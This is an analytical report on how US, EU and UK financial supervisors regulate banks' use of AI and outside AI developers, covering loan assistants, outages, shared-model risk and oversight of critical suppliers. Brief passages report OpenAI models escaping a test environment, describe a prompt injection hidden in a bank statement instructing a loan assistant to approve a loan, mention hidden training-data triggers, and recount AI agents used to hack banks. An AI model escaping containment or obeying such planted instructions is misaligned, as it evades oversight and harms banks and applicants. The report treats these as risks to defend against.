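The guidance is not binding, and the agencies won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew several older documents, including the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

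### The exclusion of generative and agentic AI

The agencies left generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, out of the guidance. They said these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models. In a footnote, the agencies tell banks to use their own risk management and governance to decide which controls to apply to generative and agentic AI.

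The guidance explains in detail how to check the loan assistant if the bank uses a regression, but has only a footnote for a language model, which is harder to understand. This boundary depends on the kind of technology, although the guidance otherwise emphasizes purpose and use.

Whether the guidance applies also depends on how the bank designs the assistant. If the language model only reads the applicant's income from a payslip and passes the figure to a regression, the guidance still covers the regression. Input quality is part of the regression's risk, so the guidance gives the bank a reason to check how well the language model reads payslips. If the language model itself recommends refusing the loan, the guidance doesn't apply to that recommendation.

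Commentators disagree about what the exclusion means. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left these tools out because no fixed framework could keep up with them, and that banks still need to govern them. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns, especially about agents.

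A language model can give two different answers to the same application, and its developer can change it after the bank has finished validating it. These technical difficulties are reasons to write different guidance for language models rather than none. The agencies promised to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". More than seven months later, OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) listed no such request.

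In February 2026 the Treasury released a voluntary risk management framework for AI in financial services. The law firm ZwillGen (2026) expects it to become a reference in examinations and contract negotiations, although it creates no legal duties. Lowenstein's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* counts 230 control objectives in it, on subjects from data and validation to suppliers. More than 100 financial institutions helped develop the framework. A small bank could use it as a checklist of questions for a developer, though 230 objectives are a lot for a bank with a handful of compliance staff.

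### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC issued a framework to help its examiners review banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, including software far less capable than a person. The framework applies mainly to the generative and agentic tools that the April guidance left out. Its 16 components include testing, human control, cybersecurity and supplier risk.

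The OCC's central principle is that a bank may classify the risk of an AI use by its potential consequences, how much authority the bank gives the system and how closely people oversee it, "rather than the technical sophistication" of the AI. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

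Suppose the payment agent pays any invoice under $10,000 that matches an order number. A supplier's computer sends the same 600 invoices twice overnight, and the agent pays both batches. If the invoices average $4,000, the bank has overpaid $2.4 million. The agent is simple enough that an engineer could read its whole program in an afternoon, but it makes payments without human approval, and the bank may struggle to get the money back. The drafting tool might run on the most capable model on the market, but if it gets a figure wrong in a memo, the employee who requested the memo can correct it before anyone acts on it.

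The bank could reduce the first risk by having an employee approve each payment. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework distinguishes this "human-in-the-loop" control from "human-on-the-loop" control, where somebody watches the system and can step in. Either control can fail if there is too much work to check. An employee approving 600 payments an hour has six seconds for each and will probably miss the duplicates.

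The principle is a sensible way to allocate examiners' time. Under a rule triggered by capability, examiners would review the drafting tool and could ignore the payment agent. The principle also lets the bank reclassify a system when its job changes. If the bank later allowed the drafting tool to send payment instructions, the tool would need much stronger controls, even though the model was the same.

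However, the comparison assumes that the drafting tool stays limited to drafting. That is a safe assumption if the model can only return text to the person who asked, but less so if it can also search the bank's files and run programs on its network. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment and into Hugging Face because they were very good at finding software flaws. A model's technical sophistication therefore affects how well a bank's restrictions hold and how much damage follows if they fail.

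The framework partly allows for this. Morrison Foerster lists a system's permissions, explainability and origin among the factors a bank may consider, and notes that a bank may treat broad permissions as a weakness that attackers can exploit. But examiners can't tell from a bank's documents how good a model is at getting around controls. The best evidence of that comes from the developer's tests.

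The framework's wording is also cautious. A bank's controls "could" increase with the consequences, and its risk classification "may" depend on those consequences. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves. Banks will surely read it anyway, since it is the best available guide to what an examiner might ask.

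### Supplier oversight

The 2023 American guidance on suppliers covers planning, choosing a supplier, negotiating the contract, monitoring and ending the relationship, according to Reg Report's *Guidance for Risk Management in Third-Party Relationships Issued by Agencies* (2023). For the loan assistant, planning would include deciding how to process applications if the model became unavailable, as happened in June 2026 when Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours.

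On 11 September 2026 the agencies proposed replacing this guidance with a less detailed version. They later extended the comment deadline to 16 December (Newsroom America, *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance*, 2026), so the 2023 version still applies.

Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that under the proposal, banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities. But if a financial technology company has a short history, refuses on-site visits or cannot share some information, the bank could decide that other factors make up for this. Examiners would take the bank's "reasonable judgment" into account.

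It would be realistic for examiners to treat AI developers the same way, because few banks have enough bargaining power to inspect a leading developer. Whether it is prudent depends on what the bank accepts instead. If the developer has no test results for payslips, the bank can run its own test on old applications. That test can't make up for missing information about the model's training, because old applications may not contain whatever triggers a hidden fault. The proposal also mentions that banks can work together on supplier risk. Twenty banks could pay for one thorough review of a model, and the developer would be more likely to cooperate with twenty customers than with one.

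The proposal would also let banks leave low-risk suppliers off their lists. That saves work, but a supplier's risk can change without a new contract. If a bank's office software supplier adds an AI feature, loan officers might start using it to summarise applications before risk managers know about it.

Getting information from suppliers is difficult outside AI too. Campbell (2026), in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, reports that regulators had the same complaint about the companies that run banks' core systems and proposed more supervision of them.

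### The EU's rules for credit and insurance

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists two financial uses of AI as high-risk. The first is assessing the creditworthiness of private individuals or giving them a credit score. The second is assessing risk and setting prices for individuals' life and health insurance. The list does not include motor insurance, home insurance or loans to companies.

The Act exempts AI that detects financial fraud from the credit category, and its recitals exclude systems that calculate how much capital a bank or insurer needs. A serious mistake in a capital calculation could endanger the whole bank, whereas a wrong credit score mainly harms one applicant. The high-risk category thus protects customers' access to services and leaves the bank's soundness to banking law.

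The rules apply based on the system's intended purpose, regardless of which model it uses. Systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment can be exempt. A tool that converts payslips into a standard format might qualify. The loan assistant would not, because the exemptions never apply to systems that profile people, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation.

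Because the bank built the assistant for its own use, it is both provider and deployer. As provider, it must manage the assistant's risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design the assistant so that people can oversee it. It must also show that the assistant is accurate and secure, and register it in an EU database. For credit and insurance, the provider assesses its own compliance and doesn't need an outside certifier.

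As the deployer, the bank must assign competent people to oversee the assistant, tell applicants that it is using the assistant, and assess the effect on their fundamental rights. Banks can meet some of the management and monitoring duties through procedures that financial law already requires, which avoids much duplicate paperwork.

The national authority that supervises a bank normally checks its compliance, although a member state can choose another authority if it coordinates with the financial supervisor. Bank supervisors know how lending works, but they may know much less about language models. They are used to checking whether a bank is solvent, and will also have to judge whether it has respected applicants' fundamental rights.

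The 16-month postponement of these duties to 2 December 2027 may have effects beyond that date, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that introduces its assistant earlier in 2027 could therefore argue that the rules don't apply, though replacing the underlying model with a much newer one would weaken that argument.

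Other EU law applies in the meantime. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks to keep a register of their technology contracts and include certain terms in them. Contracts for services that support important functions must include rights to inspect the supplier and a plan for leaving it.

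### The UK's existing rules

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its financial regulators apply their existing rules to AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers, and has said it doesn't plan to write separate rules for AI.

The PRA's principles for model risk management took effect in May 2024. Unlike the American guidance, they don't exclude generative AI. Their definition of a model includes methods whose output is qualitative, so a recommendation to refuse a loan fits it more easily than it fits the American definition, which requires a quantitative estimate. But the principles apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so they don't cover many smaller lenders.

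The FCA's main consumer protection rule, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The FCA also requires lenders to make a reasonable assessment of whether a borrower can afford the loan. Both rules apply equally whether a bank relies on a loan officer with a calculator or on a language model. Under the Senior Managers Regime, a named executive can also face personal sanctions for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

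This approach avoids disputes about what counts as AI, and regulators can apply it to a new model without waiting for legislation. But it leaves firms uncertain, because the rules don't specify how many payslips an assistant may misread and still deliver "good outcomes", or how much an executive has to understand about a language model to have taken reasonable steps. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities' "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year.

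### The loan assistant in the EU, the US and the UK

Suppose the bank uses the same assistant for consumer loans in all three places, through a subsidiary with a national charter in the United States. Its main duties would be as follows:

| | EU | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the applicant | Notice that the bank uses AI, an explanation of the decision, and human review if it is fully automated | Specific reasons for a refusal, and no discrimination | A reasonable affordability check, good outcomes, no discrimination, and human review if the decision is fully automated |
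| To the authorities | Documentation, registration and a fundamental rights assessment, from December 2027 | Sound management of risks, with closer examination of more consequential uses | Sound management of models and suppliers, with a named executive accountable |
| Main authorities | National financial supervisor, unless the country chose another; data protection authority | OCC; Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for consumer law if the bank has more than $10 billion in assets | PRA, FCA and data protection regulator |
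| Developer's duty to inform the bank | Documentation under the AI Act, plus the contract | Mainly the contract | Mainly the contract |

The American guidance on AI is the least demanding of the three, but lenders must still comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race and sex and entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. The Act also covers loans to businesses, to which the EU's high-risk rules would not apply. From January 2027, a new Colorado law will require notices to customers there and give them a right to correct mistakes.

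Giving reasons is harder with a language model than with a regression. A regression shows how much each factor contributed to the score, but a language model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with why it recommended a refusal. To test the explanations, the bank could take 500 applications that the assistant recommended refusing, citing low income, raise the income on each payslip by half and run them again. If the assistant still recommends refusing 400 of them, low income was probably not the main reason in those cases, and the bank should not give it to those applicants as the reason.

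Whether loan officers really make the decisions also matters, especially in the EU and the UK. If the assistant recommends refusing 1,000 applications in a month and the officers overturn only two, a regulator may suspect that they are accepting the recommendations without reading the files. But the assistant might simply be right, so the bank could check by giving officers a sample of the same files without the recommendations. If they then approve 15% of the applications rather than 0.2%, the assistant is influencing them heavily.

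The bank can produce all of this evidence itself, as well as figures on misread payslips and on refusals by neighbourhood or age. It needs the developer for other things:

- **The model version.** The bank's tests apply only to the version it tested. It needs to know which version is answering and to hear about changes in time to repeat the tests.
- **Known weaknesses.** An applicant could hide an instruction to approve the loan in the text of a bank statement. The developer should know how often the model follows such instructions.
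- **Applicants' data.** The bank has to know where the developer stores payslips and account statements, for how long, and whether it trains models on them.
- **Incidents and withdrawal.** The bank needs prompt warning of security failures and enough notice to move to another model before the developer retires this one.

The bank's legal position is strongest in the EU, where the developer's documentation duties cover part of this list. The high-risk rules will also require the bank and the developer to agree in writing on the information and technical access the bank needs to comply. In the United States and the UK, the bank has to negotiate for most of the items on the list. A large bank may get a fixed model version and several months' notice of changes, while a small one may have to accept the developer's standard terms.

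A bank that can't get such notice can still partly protect itself. It could run the same 500 old applications through the assistant every morning and check whether the results shift sharply. If the assistant normally recommends refusing about 60 of them and one day recommends refusing 95, something has probably changed. The bank could then stop using the assistant and send every application to a loan officer, but it would need the developer's help to find out why the results changed.

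## What financial supervisors can and cannot reach at outside developers

A bank that notices a sudden change in its loan assistant can switch it off and ask the developer what happened. The bank's supervisor can order the bank to do both, but it usually can't order the developer to answer. Often this doesn't matter, because the bank can solve the problem itself. The bank can't when the fault is inside a model it can't inspect, or when the developer's service stops. It also can't do much about other banks that use the same model and make the same mistakes, or about a model that criminals could use to attack it.

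### How many firms use the same developers

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, has the broadest figures. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the Centre surveyed 352 financial firms, 146 companies that sell AI to such firms, and 130 central banks and other financial authorities. Among the financial firms, 81% were adopting AI at some level and 40% reported an advanced stage, compared with 20% of the authorities. More than half of the firms were at least piloting AI agents, and 63% had built internal tools on outside developers' models.

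OpenAI was the most widely used developer in every group:

| Whose models they use | Financial technology firms | Traditional financial institutions | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 85% | 64% | 48% |
| Google | 64% | 47% | 22% |
| Anthropic | 42% | 24% | 12% |
| Nobody's | 2% | 9% | 24% |

Global News' *Regulators lag banks in AI as Anthropic’s Mythos raises oversight concerns* (2026) reported that 69% of all respondents "rely on" OpenAI, but the figure counts any use. A bank where three employees summarise meetings with an OpenAI model counts the same as one that sends it every loan application. Firms could also name several developers, and the answers add up to an average of between two and three per firm. Using several developers is reassuring only if one developer's model could take over another's work.

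The sample is also a poor guide to the largest banks, whose failure would do the most damage. Participation was voluntary, more than a third of the financial firms had fewer than 50 employees, and only two of the authorities were from North America. *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that nearly nine in ten large banks in the euro area already use generative AI.

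Only 18% of authorities collected information on how much firms depend on outside suppliers of AI, and 45% had no plans to start within two years.

### A model that the bank cannot inspect

In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (2026), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published 12 draft "sound practices" for financial firms that use AI. Four cover governance of the whole firm, six the stages of developing and using AI, and two cyber and supplier risks. The Board said the practices were not an international standard. It published the final version in October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

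The practices are for financial firms rather than developers. For AI agents, the draft suggested controls such as a list of prohibited actions, two approvals for a payment, and a switch that stops the agent. A bank can use all of these with a model it doesn't understand. They limit the damage when the model makes a mistake but don't help the bank find out why.

Supervisors are also trying to examine models from the outside. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, is developing a prototype called Project Noor with the Hong Kong and UK authorities. It should let supervisors check how transparent, fair and robust a bank's model is. Many such tools build a simple model that imitates the complicated one, then measure which inputs most affect the imitation's output. This can work without access to the original model's weights. It might show that the loan assistant's refusals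 depend heavily on the applicant's postcode, but it probably wouldn't reveal a hidden trigger planted in the training data.

Capability-based rules help with some of this, mainly through the AI Act's documentation duties and developers' own searches for hidden faults. PYMNTS's *Regulators Propose Audit-Ready Controls to Govern AI* points out that a firm building a fraud tool on an outside model now has its own interest in whether the developer complies with the Act.

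No developer is likely to test how well its model reads the payslips of a particular bank's customers. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Certavixx Technologies' reply to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, agrees with the OCC that the danger depends on what a bank lets a model do, though the company has its own framework to promote. The bank therefore has to test the model for its own use, and no rule about the model can replace that testing.

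Certavixx adds that yearly reviews are too slow for a model whose behaviour can change overnight. Requiring developers to announce changes in advance would help, and would be just as useful for a modest model as for the most capable one.

### Outages, updates and withdrawals

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours of a US government order. The survey's figures for Anthropic don't show how many banks this affected, because the survey ended months earlier and the order covered only two new models. Most supervisors would have had to ask their banks to find out. Banks using older Claude models could keep using them. Banks also tend to test a new model for some time before using it for important work, so the order probably interrupted more trials than loan decisions.

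A similar order could do much more harm once banks have built such a model into their daily work. Suppose a bank processes 2,000 loan applications a day with an assistant built on the model, but only 800 without it. If the model were unavailable for 12 weekdays, as Anthropic's models were, the bank would build up a backlog of 14,400 applications. Applicants could go elsewhere if only that bank were affected, but if 30 other lenders had built their assistants on the same model, many people would have to wait, and some would lose the house they wanted to buy.

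The supervisor can require each bank to have a substitute developer. This helps if one bank has to switch, but if 31 lenders switch to the same developer at once, that developer may not have enough computing capacity. Two developers may also run their models in the same cloud company's data centres. In the Cambridge survey, 88% of the financial firms that used Google's cloud also used Google's models, so one failure could cut off their access to both.

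Capability-based rules do little to keep a model available. A developer can test thoroughly for dangerous abilities, guard its weights and still have an outage every month. The rules can also cut off access to a model. The American government withdrew Anthropic's models because of what they could allegedly do, and the European Commission can restrict or recall a model under the AI Act. Such action might be right if a model is dangerous, but the officials who decide may not know which banks would then have to stop processing payments or loans.

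Foreign supervisors are in an even weaker position. The American order targeted foreign nationals, so a British bank would have been among the customers the government meant to cut off. The Bank of England can tell that bank to prepare for an interruption, but it has no authority over the US Commerce Department.

For most models, a government could reduce the harm by giving customers a few weeks to switch. It could also let banks keep using a restricted version that can read payslips but not run programs. But if attackers were already using the model against hospitals, a few weeks would be too long, and the banks would need their substitutes.

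### Many firms, one mistake

Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 5% of sound applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, a sound applicant who tries all three has a 1 in 8,000 chance of being refused by every one. If the banks use the same model in the same way, the chance could be as high as 1 in 20. Out of 100,000 sound applicants, all three would refuse about a dozen in the first case and up to 5,000 in the second.

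Each bank's error rate is 5% in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference. To find the difference, the supervisor would have to compare the banks' decisions on the same applicants or give all three banks the same test files.

Real banks would not make identical mistakes, because they have different lending criteria and give the model different instructions. One bank may use the model only to read documents, and use a regression to make the lending decision. Supervisors could measure how similar the banks' mistakes are, but most don't yet have the data.

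In financial markets, too, relying on the same model can lead many firms to act alike. Suppose 20 investment funds each hold £500 million of a government bond. A finance minister makes an ambiguous statement, and each fund sells a tenth of its holding if it considers the statement bad news. If the funds judge it independently and four of them sell, £200 million of bonds comes onto the market. If all 20 use the same model and it classifies the statement as bad news, they sell £1 billion within minutes. The price may fall far enough to make other investors sell too.

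Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), warned in a September speech that firms relying on similar models might react in the same way, according to The Brussels Times. She said that most current uses give AI little autonomy, but that agents are beginning to take on more discretion in areas such as trading strategies. The problem can arise without agents, however, because twenty human traders who read the same model's summary of the minister's statement might also all sell.

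Testing a model for capability would not reveal this danger, which comes from many funds acting at once on the model's reading of the minister, even if that reading is right and each sale is sensible. The model also doesn't have to be at the frontier, since a cheap old one could mislead 20 funds too. A trigger based on how many users a model has would come closer to catching the problem, but 20 funds are very few users.

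Market supervisors already have better tools, such as pausing trading when prices fall sharply or requiring funds to hold more cash. To use these tools well, supervisors need to know which firms rely on which models. In the Cambridge survey, only 5% of authorities collected data on market correlations driven by AI, and 57% had no plans to.

### Mythos and the banks that don't use it

Anthropic introduced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the general public. Global News reported that cybersecurity experts saw it as a serious challenge for banks, many of which run old software. The model was very good at finding software flaws, and an attacker could use that ability against a bank that had never used AI.

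Defenders can use the same ability, but they have more work to do. Suppose a model finds 300 serious flaws in a bank's systems over a weekend. The bank has to test every repair, because a faulty one could stop customers' payments. At 15 repairs a week, it needs 20 weeks to finish. An attacker with a similar model may need only one flaw that the bank hasn't fixed yet.

Financial authorities had no obvious way to deal with Anthropic, the developer of Mythos. In May, a report said that the Financial Stability Board planned to talk to the company about the model. *Global banking watchdog wants broad AI sector engagement* (Figueiredo and Gerace, 2026) reports that a Board official then said it would welcome contact with AI developers more broadly. The Board can invite developers to talk but can't compel them. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* describes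 concern about Mythos as part of the background to the Board's draft practices. But the Board said that it had not written them to address the recent risks from frontier models, although some would help.

The warnings continued over the summer. The Bank of England and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, each published a report in July (both covered in PYMNTS, *Banking Regulators Warn That AI Could Threaten Financial System*, 2026). At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, warned the G20 governments about frontier AI in a letter that said the risks "will not respect national borders" (quoted in Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026).

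A case that became public in October fits that description. The security company CrowdStrike said that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) mentions the case and describes how supervisors were reacting. According to its sources, three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI, whether they used agents in their cyber defences and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack.

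These are sensible questions, but they are all directed at banks. The Bank of England's next step is also directed at banks. Its 2027 test of whether firms can keep operating through a severe disruption will include threats from frontier AI, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). A bank that can restore its systems in a day is safer whichever model the attacker used, including one from a developer that no Western authority can reach.

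Capability-based rules are more useful here than for the other problems. A developer that has to test its models for cyber abilities can discover the danger before release. It can then limit who gets the model and give banks time to repair their systems. It can also guard the weights and watch for customers who use the model in attacks. No rule about how banks use AI could achieve this, because neither the attacker nor the developer is a bank.

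One problem with early access for defenders is deciding who gets it. Under the executive order of June 2026, the American government helps developers choose the "trusted partners" who see a model before others. A large New York bank is more likely to be chosen than a savings bank in Portugal, though the savings bank may be easier for criminals to rob. Financial supervisors could help to choose, since they know which institutions run the payment systems that everybody else depends on.

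The rules also have to cover the model the attacker uses. In the South Korean case, duties on Anthropic might have made Claude Code harder to misuse, but they would not have affected the Chinese agent. If a dangerous model's weights are public, banks have to rely almost entirely on their own defences.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The AI Act's rules on "systemic risk" do not necessarily cover what financial supervisors mean by the term. The Act puts models in its systemic-risk class mainly because of their capability, whereas financial instability depends on how firms are connected, including what they owe one another, which suppliers they share and whether they would all sell the same assets in a crisis.

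A model can therefore be in one category and not the other. Suppose 60 banks use a small, three-year-old model to match incoming payments with customers' accounts. The model is far from the frontier, but if it fails, salaries may not arrive. A new frontier model that only a few research laboratories use might belong in the Act's higher tier from its first day, even if no bank depends on it.

Of the four risks that the Act's Code of Practice names, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons has no particular connection to finance. The others overlap with the dangers to banks to different degrees:

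| Danger to the financial system | Closest risk in the Code | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use a model to break into banks | Cyber offence | Large |
| A bank can't stop an agent that makes payments | Loss of control | Partial, because the bank may simply have given the agent too many permissions |
| False messages start a run on a healthy bank | Harmful manipulation | Partial, if a model is used on a large scale |
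| Loan assistants refuse sound applicants | None | Very small |
| A widely used model becomes unavailable | None | Very small |
| Funds using the same model sell together | None | Very small |

The European Commission could add financial instability to the list of risks that developers must examine. This would be worth doing for cyberattacks on payment systems, because a developer can test for them on a copy of such a system. It would achieve less for the risks in the last three rows. A developer doesn't know how a bank has set up its loan assistant, and may not even know that a fund uses its model if the fund gets it through a cloud company. A developer asked to predict a bond market crash would probably produce a long document of little use.

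### Direct oversight of critical third parties

Financial authorities in the UK and the EU can also oversee a developer directly if financial firms depend heavily enough on it as a supplier. Capability is not part of the test, so the authorities could end up overseeing the developer of an unremarkable model but not the developer of a dangerous one.

The UK Treasury can designate a supplier as critical if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA can then make rules for those services, demand information and investigate. Their rules, in force since January 2025, require a designated supplier to test its resilience and report serious incidents. As a last resort, the regulators can restrict it from serving financial firms.

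When Parliament's Treasury Committee examined the regime in January 2026, a year after it started, the Treasury had not designated any companies. The Committee urged the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers.

A review for the FCA by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, reached a similar view in July. According to PYMNTS's *UK Watchdog Urged to Consider Broader Oversight of AI Financial Firms* (2026), Mills recommended strengthening the FCA's authority over critical third parties, including major AI developers. The review also said the FCA should consider whether models from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic belong within its remit if they come to play a larger part in consumer finance. It didn't call for a wholesale change to the present system, which regulates financial activities. The government would have to make any extension of the FCA's powers, because the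 FCA can't extend them itself.

The recommendation about the FCA's remit deals with people who get financial advice directly from a chatbot, which oversight of suppliers can't address. If somebody asks a chatbot which mortgage to take, no bank has bought anything and there may be no regulated firm to supervise. Designating the chatbot's developer as a critical supplier would make the service more reliable for banks, but it would not decide who is responsible for bad mortgage advice.

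Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), the three EU agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets decide which technology suppliers are critical enough to the financial sector to be overseen directly. They consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how many important firms depend on it and how easily those firms could replace it. Much of the evidence comes from financial firms' registers of technology contracts. The agencies' first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The agencies update the list every year, so a developer that banks come to depend on can be added.

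One of the agencies then leads the oversight of each supplier. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. These penalties can total about 0.5% of annual turnover, compared with a maximum fine of 3% under the AI Act.

The supplier can refuse to follow the recommendations but must explain why. National supervisors can ultimately make banks stop using the supplier. This threat is strong when a few banks use the supplier but much less credible when 200 banks can't do without it, because ending the service would cause the disruption the law is meant to prevent.

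Direct oversight would help most with continuity. Inspectors could check whether a developer has enough spare capacity, how it tests updates and how much warning it gives before retiring a model. They could also ask why a loan assistant's results suddenly changed. But these regimes are designed to keep services running securely, and it is less clear how far they cover a model that stays available but becomes slightly worse at reading payslips.

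Supervisors' reach also has gaps, some of which depend on how a bank gets its model. If the bank buys access through Amazon's cloud, its contract is with Amazon, and the authorities may have to ask Amazon about a model that another company developed. If the bank downloads free weights and runs them itself, there may be no supplier to oversee. A developer whose model poses a threat to banks but who doesn't supply them has no reason to be on the list of supervised suppliers.

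Under the Bank Service Company Act of 1962, American bank regulators can examine companies that perform services such as bookkeeping for banks. It is unclear how well the act applies to a developer that sells access to a general-purpose model. State attorneys general wanted Congress to do more, and in September they warned it that AI threatens the financial system. In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal banking agencies, which had left agentic AI out of their guidance all year.

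A bank remains responsible even when supervisors oversee its supplier. In the Cambridge survey, 38% of authorities thought the regulated firm should be primarily accountable for harm from AI, but only 18% of firms and 16% of AI vendors agreed.

### Sharing information between authorities

AI authorities and financial authorities each hold information that the other needs to judge the danger to the financial system well. The EU's AI Office hears about frontier models early and receives reports of serious incidents. Financial authorities know which banks use which suppliers, and for what.

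Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that its model often obeys instructions hidden in documents, such as a line of white text in a bank statement. The AI Office doesn't know which banks let the model read statements, but the banks' DORA registers might show that 140 of them have contracts with the developer. Supervisors could ask those banks to send statements to a loan officer until the developer fixes the fault. Without the warning, each bank might learn of the problem only after lending money to a fraudster.

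Authorities in this example might hesitate to share the warning, because one that reaches 140 banks may also reach criminals, and the developer may report less next time if its disclosures leak. The AI Office could first tell a few supervisors what the banks should stop doing, without explaining how the attack works. It could give everybody the details once a fix was available.

Some channels for sharing information already exist. Under the AI Act, national authorities that check banks' high-risk AI systems are supposed to pass information to the ECB if it may matter for its supervision of banks. That information covers how banks use AI, not what the AI Office learns from developers. In New York, one department will house both AI and bank supervisors, who could share information informally if the law on confidential information allows it.

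Financial supervisors would also need people who can understand the information they receive. A bank examiner who reads that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks can't tell from that result whether to worry about a payment system. Almost a quarter of the authorities in the Cambridge survey used no general-purpose models. Supervisors could borrow specialists from an AI authority, or ask it to run the test on software that banks use.

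Authorities can't share information that nobody has collected. The AI Office doesn't test loan assistants, and no incident report will show that 20 funds are about to sell the same bond, so financial authorities have to gather that evidence from the firms they supervise. Sharing information also doesn't give a supervisor any power over a developer, although the supervisor may learn from it which authority has that power.

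A financial authority's advice would be most useful before a government takes a model off the market. The authority could say which payment systems would stop, how long banks would need to switch, and whether restricting the model would be enough. The Bank of England is preparing an exercise on how financial authorities would respond together to several simultaneous cyber incidents, Business Quarter reports. The Bank could invite an AI authority and two or three developers, and add a scenario in which one developer has to withdraw its model on a Friday evening.
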